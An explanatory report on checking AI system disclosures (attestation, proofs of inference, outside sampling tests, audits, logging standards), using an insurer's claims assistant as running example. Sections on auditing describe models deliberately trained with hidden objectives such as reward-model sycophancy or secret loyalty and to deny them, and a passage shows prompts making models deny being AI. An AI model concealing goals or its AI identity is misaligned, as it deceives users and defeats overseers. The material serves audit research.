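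For the claims assistant, attestation could cover the weights, their precision, the serving software, and any hidden prompt or filter that loads with them. It would not cover the insurer's own software, which assembles the request and displays the reply, unless that also ran on secure hardware. The policy files are harder to include because they change often, so the software would have to hash each file as it read it and add the hash to the signed record.

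If the weights are secret, the log can contain only their hash. That lets the public check whether the model has changed, but not how it behaves. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed "attestable audits", in which the developer puts its model into a secure machine and the auditor adds the test, and neither sees the other's material. The machine runs the test and signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test. If a service later attests to the same model hash, its customers know that the score applies to the model they are using. This could do much to connect safety reports to the systems actually running, provided that the hidden prompt and filters are also the same.

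Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker. The user has to believe that nobody has stolen the maker's signing keys, that the chip's internal software has no serious bugs, and that an attacker cannot extract secrets through side channels such as timing. Attestation also depends on particular graphics processors (GPUs) and does not extend to the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. Song proposes a rival method, but these weaknesses are well known.

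Relying on a chip maker to verify a disclosure helps some overseers more than others. An insurance regulator gains a lot by trusting the chip maker instead of the insurer, because the chip maker has no interest in whether flooded customers miss a deadline. Two governments checking each other's models might not accept either country's chips.

Attestation usually slows a model by only a few per cent, and firms have their own reasons to install it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this kind of hardware as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. The same hardware could support disclosure if the company let outsiders check the measurements.

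### Proving that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference does not require trusting a chip maker. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the claim as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *y* is the reply, *x* is the prompt, *r* is a random seed that the server did not choose, and *W* is the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to *W*, then attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

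Checking a computation can take far fewer steps than repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a host claims that the product of two grids *A* and *B*, each 4,096 by 4,096, is *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion steps. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *v*, compute *A*(*Bv*) and *Cv*, and compare them, which takes about 50 million steps. In the number system that Solberg chose, if even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two results will match by chance at most once in about two billion tries. Complete proof systems build on similar ideas and add commitments, so that the checker does not need the grids. Some also add random masking, so that the proof reveals nothing about the grids.

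These methods work only with whole numbers, but commercial models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. Designers therefore build a whole-number version of the model and prove what that version does.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that does this for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second, so a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds. A year earlier, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) had cited a system that took 2,646 seconds per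 token for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, the system Solberg released the same month.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion active parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, all parameters active |
| What one proof covers | One token by default, or every token under a looser rule | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
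| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
| Does it keep the weights secret? | Yes, for about 16 million requests per commitment | No, about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's is measured against a common serving program on eight GPUs and Sable's against Solberg's own engine. The difference in coverage matters more to the flooded customer. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that the host had cut short, so "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" would pass even if the model had gone on to state the deadline. Sable would catch this, but its proofs leak information, so it is suitable only for open-weight models.

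Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At 10,000 requests a day, proving every request to the insurer's assistant would cost $640 a day. Instead, the host could commit to a record of every reply, and the regulator could then choose 100 at random for proof, which would cost $6.40. If the host had used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

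The whole-number version can differ from the model that customers normally get. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinarily produced replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. An honest host would therefore fail the strict check unless it also served the whole-number version. Solberg has shown that this is possible, with an engine that under heavy load generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format. On a standard text, however, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agreed on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Test scores were closer, though. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on school mathematics and general knowledge.

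Song's method tries to avoid this problem by checking the computation that actually ran. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each reply, the method checks a random sample of the steps and accepts small rounding differences. This covers layers that the other proofs leave out, but at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the steps. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it reports complete proofs only for small models.

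Under Song's scheme, the regulator could confirm that the insurer had used the same prompt since September but could not read the plumber line in it. Similarly, a proof can show that the model answered from a particular retrieved passage but not that the passage was the right one for a customer with a 2025 policy.

Some researchers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only the values along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier full proof system, took 388 seconds to prove it. The proof includes the weights on the path, so each check reveals a little of the model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August and claims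 to have made proofs of inference practical. The company's published benchmarks are early results from a single GPU, limited to 16,000 tokens.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds of proving work for a model with 13 billion parameters, but that covers one challenge of 512 tokens, while a full training run processes trillions.

People who accept these proofs still have to trust software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match. Someone also has to connect the commitment to a model that people know something about. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for an open model from the published weights, but an auditor would have to do this in private for a closed one.

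### Comparing samples from the outside

Attestation and proofs require the provider's cooperation. An outsider can test a system without that cooperation by comparing its answers with those of a reference, such as a copy of the model she runs herself or the same service a month earlier.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the reference and to the service, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 40% of positions on average, two from the service agree at 42%, and one from the reference and one from the service agree at 35%. The test statistic is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. If both were the same model, the three averages would be about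 equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or higher, she concludes that the service differs from the reference.

In simulations at this sample size, the test detected a typical change, such as compression or a hidden watermark, about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It usually detected light fine-tuning too. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, though it caught swaps between Llama models only about 75% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

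Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights, and every audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine firms had disclosed changes that could affect answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that nobody shared the results with the providers before publication.

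A failed test does not show the cause, which could be compression, a hidden prompt or a bug, and it does not necessarily mean the service is worse. But it gives the insurer a reason to ask its host for an explanation.

A tester who has the weights can learn more from fewer answers. In a method by Karvonen and colleagues, the host reveals the seed behind the model's random choices, and the tester uses it to regenerate the reply on her own copy. She should get nearly the same tokens. More than 98% match when the host is honest, and the rest differ because of rounding. The method distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the tester and the host used different GPUs.

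Karvonen and colleagues also offer a method that needs only two tokens, but the host must supply a fingerprint of the model's internal values. A dishonest host can write any text it likes, run the real model over that text and send a perfect fingerprint. Replaying with the seed closes this loophole because it also tests how the host chose the words.

Both replay methods need the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It looks for prompts at which the model is almost undecided between two next words, because a tiny change in the weights can change which one it picks. If the assistant answered such a prompt with "yes" half the time in September and nearly always answers "no" in October, something has changed. The method costs about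 a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. An insurer could run it every day to detect an unannounced update, but it would not learn which layer had changed or whether customers were affected.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the insurer claims that its filters stop 20% of messages about injuries, and the regulator suspects that the figure has risen to 30% since September. She has a set of such messages and a fixed September copy of the system to compare with the live one. She wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. A standard formula gives the number of questions she must send to each version:

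*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. If the regulator sends 290 messages to each version and finds no significant difference, she has reasonable evidence against a rise of ten points or more on messages like hers, although she would miss a rise of exactly ten points one time in five. She would probably miss a rise of three points, and the result is no evidence about other kinds of message.

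Partial changes are much harder to detect. Suppose a router now sends 10% of messages to a different version that refuses 30% of the time, and the rest to the old one. The overall refusal rate rises only to 21%, and the regulator would need about 25,600 messages for each version to detect the change. A provider could also recognise a tester's account and treat it well, so she should send her questions from ordinary accounts and vary the wording.

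*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares such tests to a trial, in which one side benefits from a presumption that the other has to overturn. If the regulator presumes that nothing has changed and can afford only 50 questions, the insurer benefits. She could reverse the presumption and require the insurer to show that the refusal rate has risen by less than, say, five points. The insurer would then have to pay for enough questions to settle the matter.

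### What auditors can find with more access

A test of refusals works because the regulator knows what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied audits in which the auditors lack that knowledge. They trained a model with a hidden objective to do whatever it believed would score highly with the software that rates answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

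Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, attacked the model with unusual prompts, and examined its internal workings. The fourth team could only query the model, as a customer can, and did not find it. The experiment had only four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which made the difference.

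For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with the best tools. These tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, then sampled the target in unusual ways, such as by writing the opening words of its reply or asking it to write the user's next message. Tools that read the model's internal values did worse than these. They helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit but often did harm with the hardest, and a tool meant to push the model towards honesty cut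 the success rate to 22.3%.

This does not necessarily contradict Marks and colleagues, because *AuditBench* did not give the agent the training data, which the successful teams had. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers found that it sometimes failed to use good evidence or to tell it apart from noise, and human experts might do better. Customers cannot always use the tools that worked best. Many chat products do not let users write the start of the model's reply, and few let them remove the chat format. An auditor could therefore need special permission even for a test that does not look inside the model.

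Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should at least have the right to query a system, because the results clearly come from the system itself, the same test works on different products, and the firm does not have to reveal its code or data. The paper accepts that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that auditors sometimes need more access, but considers full access to the training process often unnecessary.

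*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues, by contrast, that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. With the weights, auditors can design stronger attacks, retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities, and study how it works. Documents, code and internal test results also help them decide where to look.

The two positions differ less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can find out whether the claims assistant omits the deadline by asking it two hundred questions about burst pipes. Those questions would not reveal a secret loyalty that the model shows only when someone mentions a particular country. For finding such a loyalty, the experiments support giving auditors unusual ways to query the model and, where possible, access to the training data. *AuditBench*'s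 figures give weaker support for sharing the weights, though better tools could change this. An auditor who receives the weights should also receive proof, such as an attested hash, that customers are using the same ones.

The table shows what each method can establish about each layer.

| Layer | Hash or commitment | Attestation | Cryptographic proof | Tests from outside | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
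| Training data | Fixes the contents on a date | Possible if training ran on secure hardware | Early research only | Rarely informative | Auditors can search it for causes of bad behaviour |
| Weights | Fixes the version | Shows which file the host loaded | Shows that the reply came from them | Detects most swaps, given a reference | Allows retraining and study of internal values |
| Numerical precision | Only if the hash covers the compressed file | Covered with the serving software | Fixed, but for a whole-number version or within a tolerance | Detects 4-bit, often misses 16-bit | Auditor reads the settings |
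| Developer's prompt | Fixes the text | Covered if it loads with the model | Song's scheme covers it and keeps it hidden | May detect a change | Auditor reads it and tests its effect |
| Insurer's prompt | Fixes the text | Needs secure hardware at the insurer | Covered if the proof treats it as part of the input | May detect a change | Auditor reads it beside the policy files |
| Retrieved documents | Fixes each file, and the firm can reveal one alone | Only if the software hashes each file it reads | Shows that the model received the passage, not that it is correct | Reveals wrong answers | Auditor compares them with the policies |
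| Router | Fixes the rules | Shows which rules are running | Shows which model answered a proven request | Weak if it diverts few requests | Auditor checks the logs |
| Safety filters | Fixes the rules | Covered if they run on the same machine | Outside the systems described here | Measures refusal rates | Auditor reads thresholds and past decisions |
| Tools | Fixes the code | Shows the code, not the truth of its results | Tool results count only as input | Tester can compare results with known facts | Auditor checks records of what the tools did |

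## Transparency by design

Transparency by design means building a system so that, as it runs, it produces the information its overseers will need, and nobody has to describe the system later from memory. Most checks on a disclosure depend on records made at the time. If an insurer did not keep the prompt its system used in September, an auditor cannot read it in December, however much access she has.

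### From privacy by design to nine principles

The phrase is modeled on "privacy by design", which the Canadian privacy regulator Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s. She argued that companies could protect privacy without giving up their other aims if they planned for it from the start. The EU later made a version of this a legal duty in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) hoped that transparency could also go from broad principle to law. They proposed nine principles, which the table applies to the claims assistant.

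| Phase | Principle | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | 1. Plan for transparency from the start | Decide before launch how a customer could trace an answer to a policy file |
| | 2. Cover the whole decision process | Document how the prompt, search and filters together produce an answer |
| | 3. Suit the information to its audience | Show the customer one passage, and give the regulator the full prompt |
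| Explaining it in use | 4. Explain what data the system uses and how | State that the assistant searches policy files, and when a person reviews a claim |
| | 5. Explain and justify the criteria | Give the reason for sending some claims to an inspector |
| | 6. Disclose risks and what reduces them | Warn that the assistant may quote the wrong year's policy |
| Managing it | 7. Allow inspection and audits | Let auditors change the policy year in a test copy and compare the answers |
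| | 8. Respond to questions and concerns | Give the phone number of someone who can look up an answer |
| | 9. Report regularly | Publish how many answers customers disputed and how many were wrong |

The first principle affects how much work the others require. If the insurer builds its policy index without dates, it must rebuild the index before it can show the customer that her 30-day deadline came from a 2026 policy. Including a date field from the start would have taken almost no extra work.

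Felzmann and colleagues write mainly for engineers, but they acknowledge that their approach is "not a methodology in the narrow sense" because it supplies no technical tools. It also gives outsiders no way to measure its success. They suggest that the best level of transparency gives people as much as they want. This is a poor guide for the flooded customer, who did not know that the policy had two versions and so had no reason to ask which one the assistant had used.

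*Transparency as design publicity* proposes a standard that is easier to check. A firm would publish the value its system serves, how the designers translated that value into something a machine can work with, and how well the system performs. It would also show that it applies the design consistently. The insurer's value might be that customers claim in time, and its designers might translate that into the share of answers that state the deadline. Anyone who then saw the instruction to wait for a plumber would notice that it contradicts that value.

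### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, has tried to make transparency testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes its draft standard for autonomous systems, including chatbots. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form the recipient can understand.

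The draft names five groups of recipients: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor only has to decide whether a system has the feature that a level requires. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same five groups and five levels in the published version, IEEE 7001-2021.

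For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version for robots, so applying it to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for the claims assistant | What an investigator learns about the 30-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record and play back the situation around an accident | Save the conversation as the customer saw it | The assistant told her 30 days |
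| 2 | Log sensor inputs, user commands and outputs, with times | Log messages, retrieved passages, tool calls and replies | The figure came from the 2026 policy |
| 3 | Use an existing standard format and add high-level decisions | Add the router's choice, the search ranking and any filter action | The search ranked the 2026 file first |
| 4 | Add the reasons for those decisions | Add the scores and rules behind each choice | The index had no 2025 file to choose |
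| 5 | Give investigators tools to visualise the log | Provide a viewer that sets each step beside that day's files | The same facts, sooner |

Level 2 would be enough to find the clerk's mistake if the investigator also knew which policy the customer held. It might not be enough to find the plumber line, because a system prompt is neither a sensor input nor a user's command, and a log that followed the robot wording literally could omit it. An investigator would then see the assistant's bad advice but not the instruction that caused it, so the insurer would need to add the prompt's version to the log at level 2.

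At level 3, users can ask the system "why did you just do that?" and get an answer. Most robots could not do this in 2021. A chatbot answers readily, but the model may simply write a plausible reason, and the standard's definition requires an honest account of the real causes. The insurer could meet this requirement by having ordinary software read the log and display the passage, its date and the policy year.

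Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so the insurer could comply by publishing a user manual. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading for this reason, and want firms to state the level for each group. They also use a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots to show how a firm can apply the levels before it builds anything. The company chooses level 3 for investigators and explains that it does not need levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. If the insurer had to explain in writing why it did not need a log, it would at least have to consider whether it needed one.

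### Building the records in

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which show what it did, and records about it, which show how people designed and changed it. The insurer needs both. A log can show that an answer came from edit 31 of the prompt, but only a change record shows who made the edit and why.

The insurer could keep its prompt in version-control software, which stores every edit, and block any edit that lacks an author, a reason and a second person's approval. The manager who added the plumber line would then have had to give a reason, but she might have written "improve customer journey", which reveals nothing. A better form would ask what effect she expected on claims and require her to submit the system's answers to a standard set of questions with and without the line. Those results would have shown the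 drop in answers that mention the deadline before any customer saw the change.

The software that assembles each request should also write the log entry, because it has access to every component at that moment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference shown to the customer | C-48213 |
| Time | 24 September 2026, 14:02 |
| Model name in the API response | August 2026 snapshot |
| Insurer's prompt | Edit 31, with its hash |
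| Developer's prompt | Not disclosed by supplier |
| Retrieved passage | Home policy 2026, section 4, version 2 |
| Filters and tools | No filter acted, no claim opened |
| Reasoning limit | Medium |

The customer can quote the reference on the phone, and the person who answers can find the passage. Each entry identifies the prompt by a 64-character hash instead of copying it. At 10,000 requests a day, the hashes would take up 0.64 megabytes, while copies of a 30,000-character prompt would take up about 300 megabytes. The insurer would need to keep one copy of each version of the prompt so that the hashes can be matched to the text.

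These pointers are reliable only if nobody reuses a name. The insurer can request a fixed model snapshot instead of an alias, and it can keep fixed versions of its policy files too. The clerk would then have had to add the 2026 file beside the 2025 one instead of overwriting it. The search could have picked the file that matched the customer's policy and given her the right deadline, so a rule meant to help investigators would also have prevented the error.

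At each release, the same software could compile the component list, the test results and the reasons for each change into a document, and publish the parts meant for the public. A person would still have to write an honest account of the product's weaknesses, because the software could not. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers from the University of California, Berkeley, advises documenting models for the people who build with them and whole systems for the people who deploy them.

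Few customers would read either document. Smith and Luka report a survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers in which only 32% of the users had ever opened a model card, a developer's summary of its model. Users prioritized sources, privacy information and signs of the system's confidence, while developers and policymakers cared more about training data and independent audits. Google funded the guide, but the users' priorities fit the case of the flooded customer, who needed a dated source beside the answer.

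### Whether a system admits to being AI

Developers can also try to train a model to disclose that it is AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes that models do this whenever a user asks directly. A companion app could still play a character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it could not claim to be human. The study's main argument is that this behaviour stays with the model wherever it is deployed, whereas a deployer can leave a label off a website and a phone call has nowhere to display one.

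Researchers tested whether current models identify themselves as AI when asked. Each model got 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, ten times each, for 7,000 trials per model. Six models answered in text, and two of them also answered in speech, to questions asked in six voices. GPT-4o, one of the six, judged whether each reply, including its own, clearly identified the speaker as AI. On a sample of replies, its judgements agreed closely with human ones.

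With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models nearly always disclosed that they were AI. When the prompt gave them a name, sex and age, the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of the text models. An instruction never to admit to being AI cut it below 1.5% for every text model. Even when "Always disclose you are AI when asked" was added at the start of the prompts, the rate stayed below 25% with that instruction in place. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text.

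In these tests, one sentence from a deployer removed the behaviour, although the proposal's main attraction was that deployers could not remove it. An honest firm could also weaken it by accident. If the insurer told its assistant to be "Emma, a friendly claims adviser aged 34", some customers who asked whether Emma was a person might get a misleading answer. The tests used single questions in English, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

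Gausen and colleagues suggest rewarding honest answers about identity in training, training models against prompts that try to suppress those answers, and adding filters that catch evasive replies. The rule to answer honestly would have to rank above any instruction a deployer can write. They reject a fixed password such as "AI alert" because attackers would know which phrase to train the model to ignore. These measures don't help a person who doesn't think to ask, such as a parent who hears a cloned voice of their child demanding a ransom. The IEEE draft's lowest level for the public is better on this point because it requires a system to identify itself at the start.

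### Staff and customers in the logs

Record-keeping also changes the behaviour of the people being recorded. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", after a 1993 account by the scholar Philip Agre of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful.

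But 23 respondents had seen employees resist or evade the records. One described people making mass changes to information to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. Software that saves every edit would expose this, but people can also move what they want to hide to a place that isn't tracked. A manager who knows that the regulator reads the prompt's history could put the plumber advice in a policy file instead, so the insurer would have to record edits to those files too.

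Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One said an "Orwellian feeling" made colleagues less focused. The insurer's records would name the clerk who replaced the 2025 file. If the insurer used them to discipline him, the next clerk might conceal a mistake instead of reporting it, and customers would get wrong deadlines for longer. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict using such records to monitor staff.

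The survey relied on volunteers from a paid online panel, most with five years' experience or less, who described their own workplaces. It shows that these effects occur, but not how common they are elsewhere.

Customers appear in the logs too, and 41% of respondents said their organisations recorded information about users. Data protection law requires firms to keep only the personal data they need, for only as long as they need it, which conflicts with keeping enough to investigate anything later. For example, Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

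The insurer could reduce the conflict by storing the two kinds of record separately. The configuration entries would contain no personal details if the insurer left out names and messages, so it could keep them for years. It could delete the conversations once the time for disputes had passed, and let customers download their own copies. Until the conversations were deleted, the customer's reference number would connect them to the configuration entries.

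### Who chooses what to record

*Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), by Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, raises the more basic objection that designers who build values into technology often settle political questions in private, and the result looks like a technical fact rather than a choice. Designers also tend to promote one value at the expense of others, and the regulators who might correct them often lack technical expertise.

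A log's list of fields can hide a choice of this kind. Suppose the insurer's engineers record only conversations that end with an answer. The regulator would get a complete and accurate log of answers but never see the customers who gave up after the third unhelpful question. The engineers may have left those conversations out only to save space. Wong (2025) writes in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that design tools for ethics usually overlook the organisational politics that limit what tech workers can do. An engineer who noticed the missing conversations might not have the authority to add them to the log.

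Mulligan and Bamberger want to keep the approach but propose four rules for it: keep designs modest and flexible, put human and public rights first, give regulators the authority and skills they need, and keep policymaking public. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2026), they apply the framework to the Biden administration's AI initiatives and favour strengthening agencies with subject expertise. For the claims assistant, this points to the insurance regulator. She could publish a proposed list of fields, invite comments from insurers and consumer groups, and require a result, such as being able to reconstruct any disputed answer, instead of a particular technology.

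Consulting on the list would be slower than leaving it to engineers, and large insurers might dominate the process. But keeping no log is also a choice about values, and it favours the insurer in every dispute.

### What has happened where firms built it in

Logging is already common, but organisations do it mainly for their own purposes. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 87% of organisations automatically recorded information about their systems. Most (74%) kept records to monitor or improve performance, while 31% did so to comply with the law. At least 19% had added record-keeping to systems already in use, and 16% had found problems in their records, such as missing details.

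In an early example of reporting under public pressure, some social media companies publish regular totals of the posts they remove. Felzmann and colleagues report criticism that these totals are mostly for show, while people whose posts disappear often cannot find out why or how to follow up. If the insurer published a yearly accuracy figure but could not trace individual answers, its customers would be in the same position.

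Disclosure has been more dependable where software enforces it. iPhones check Apple's public log before they contact its AI servers, so Apple cannot forget to make an entry. xAI updated its published copy of Grok's prompts by hand, and the copy was incomplete.

IEEE 7001 has much less of a track record. Both worked examples by Winfield and colleagues concern fictional products. The IEEE Standards Association runs a certification programme that covers transparency, but its description of the standard names no company that has adopted it. Developers have meanwhile become less open by one measure. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited by Smith and Luka, fell by 17 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025.

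Aviation provides the best evidence that built-in records make a technology safer. Investigators rely on flight recorders to learn why an aircraft crashed, and Winfield and colleagues credit the investigation process with helping to make commercial flying so safe. Driverless cars had simpler recorders. According to the IEEE Standards Association, companies often shared the data voluntarily, but it showed investigators only what had gone wrong, not why. An insurer that saved its AI system's conversations but not the prompt, files and settings behind them would leave its regulator with the same problem.
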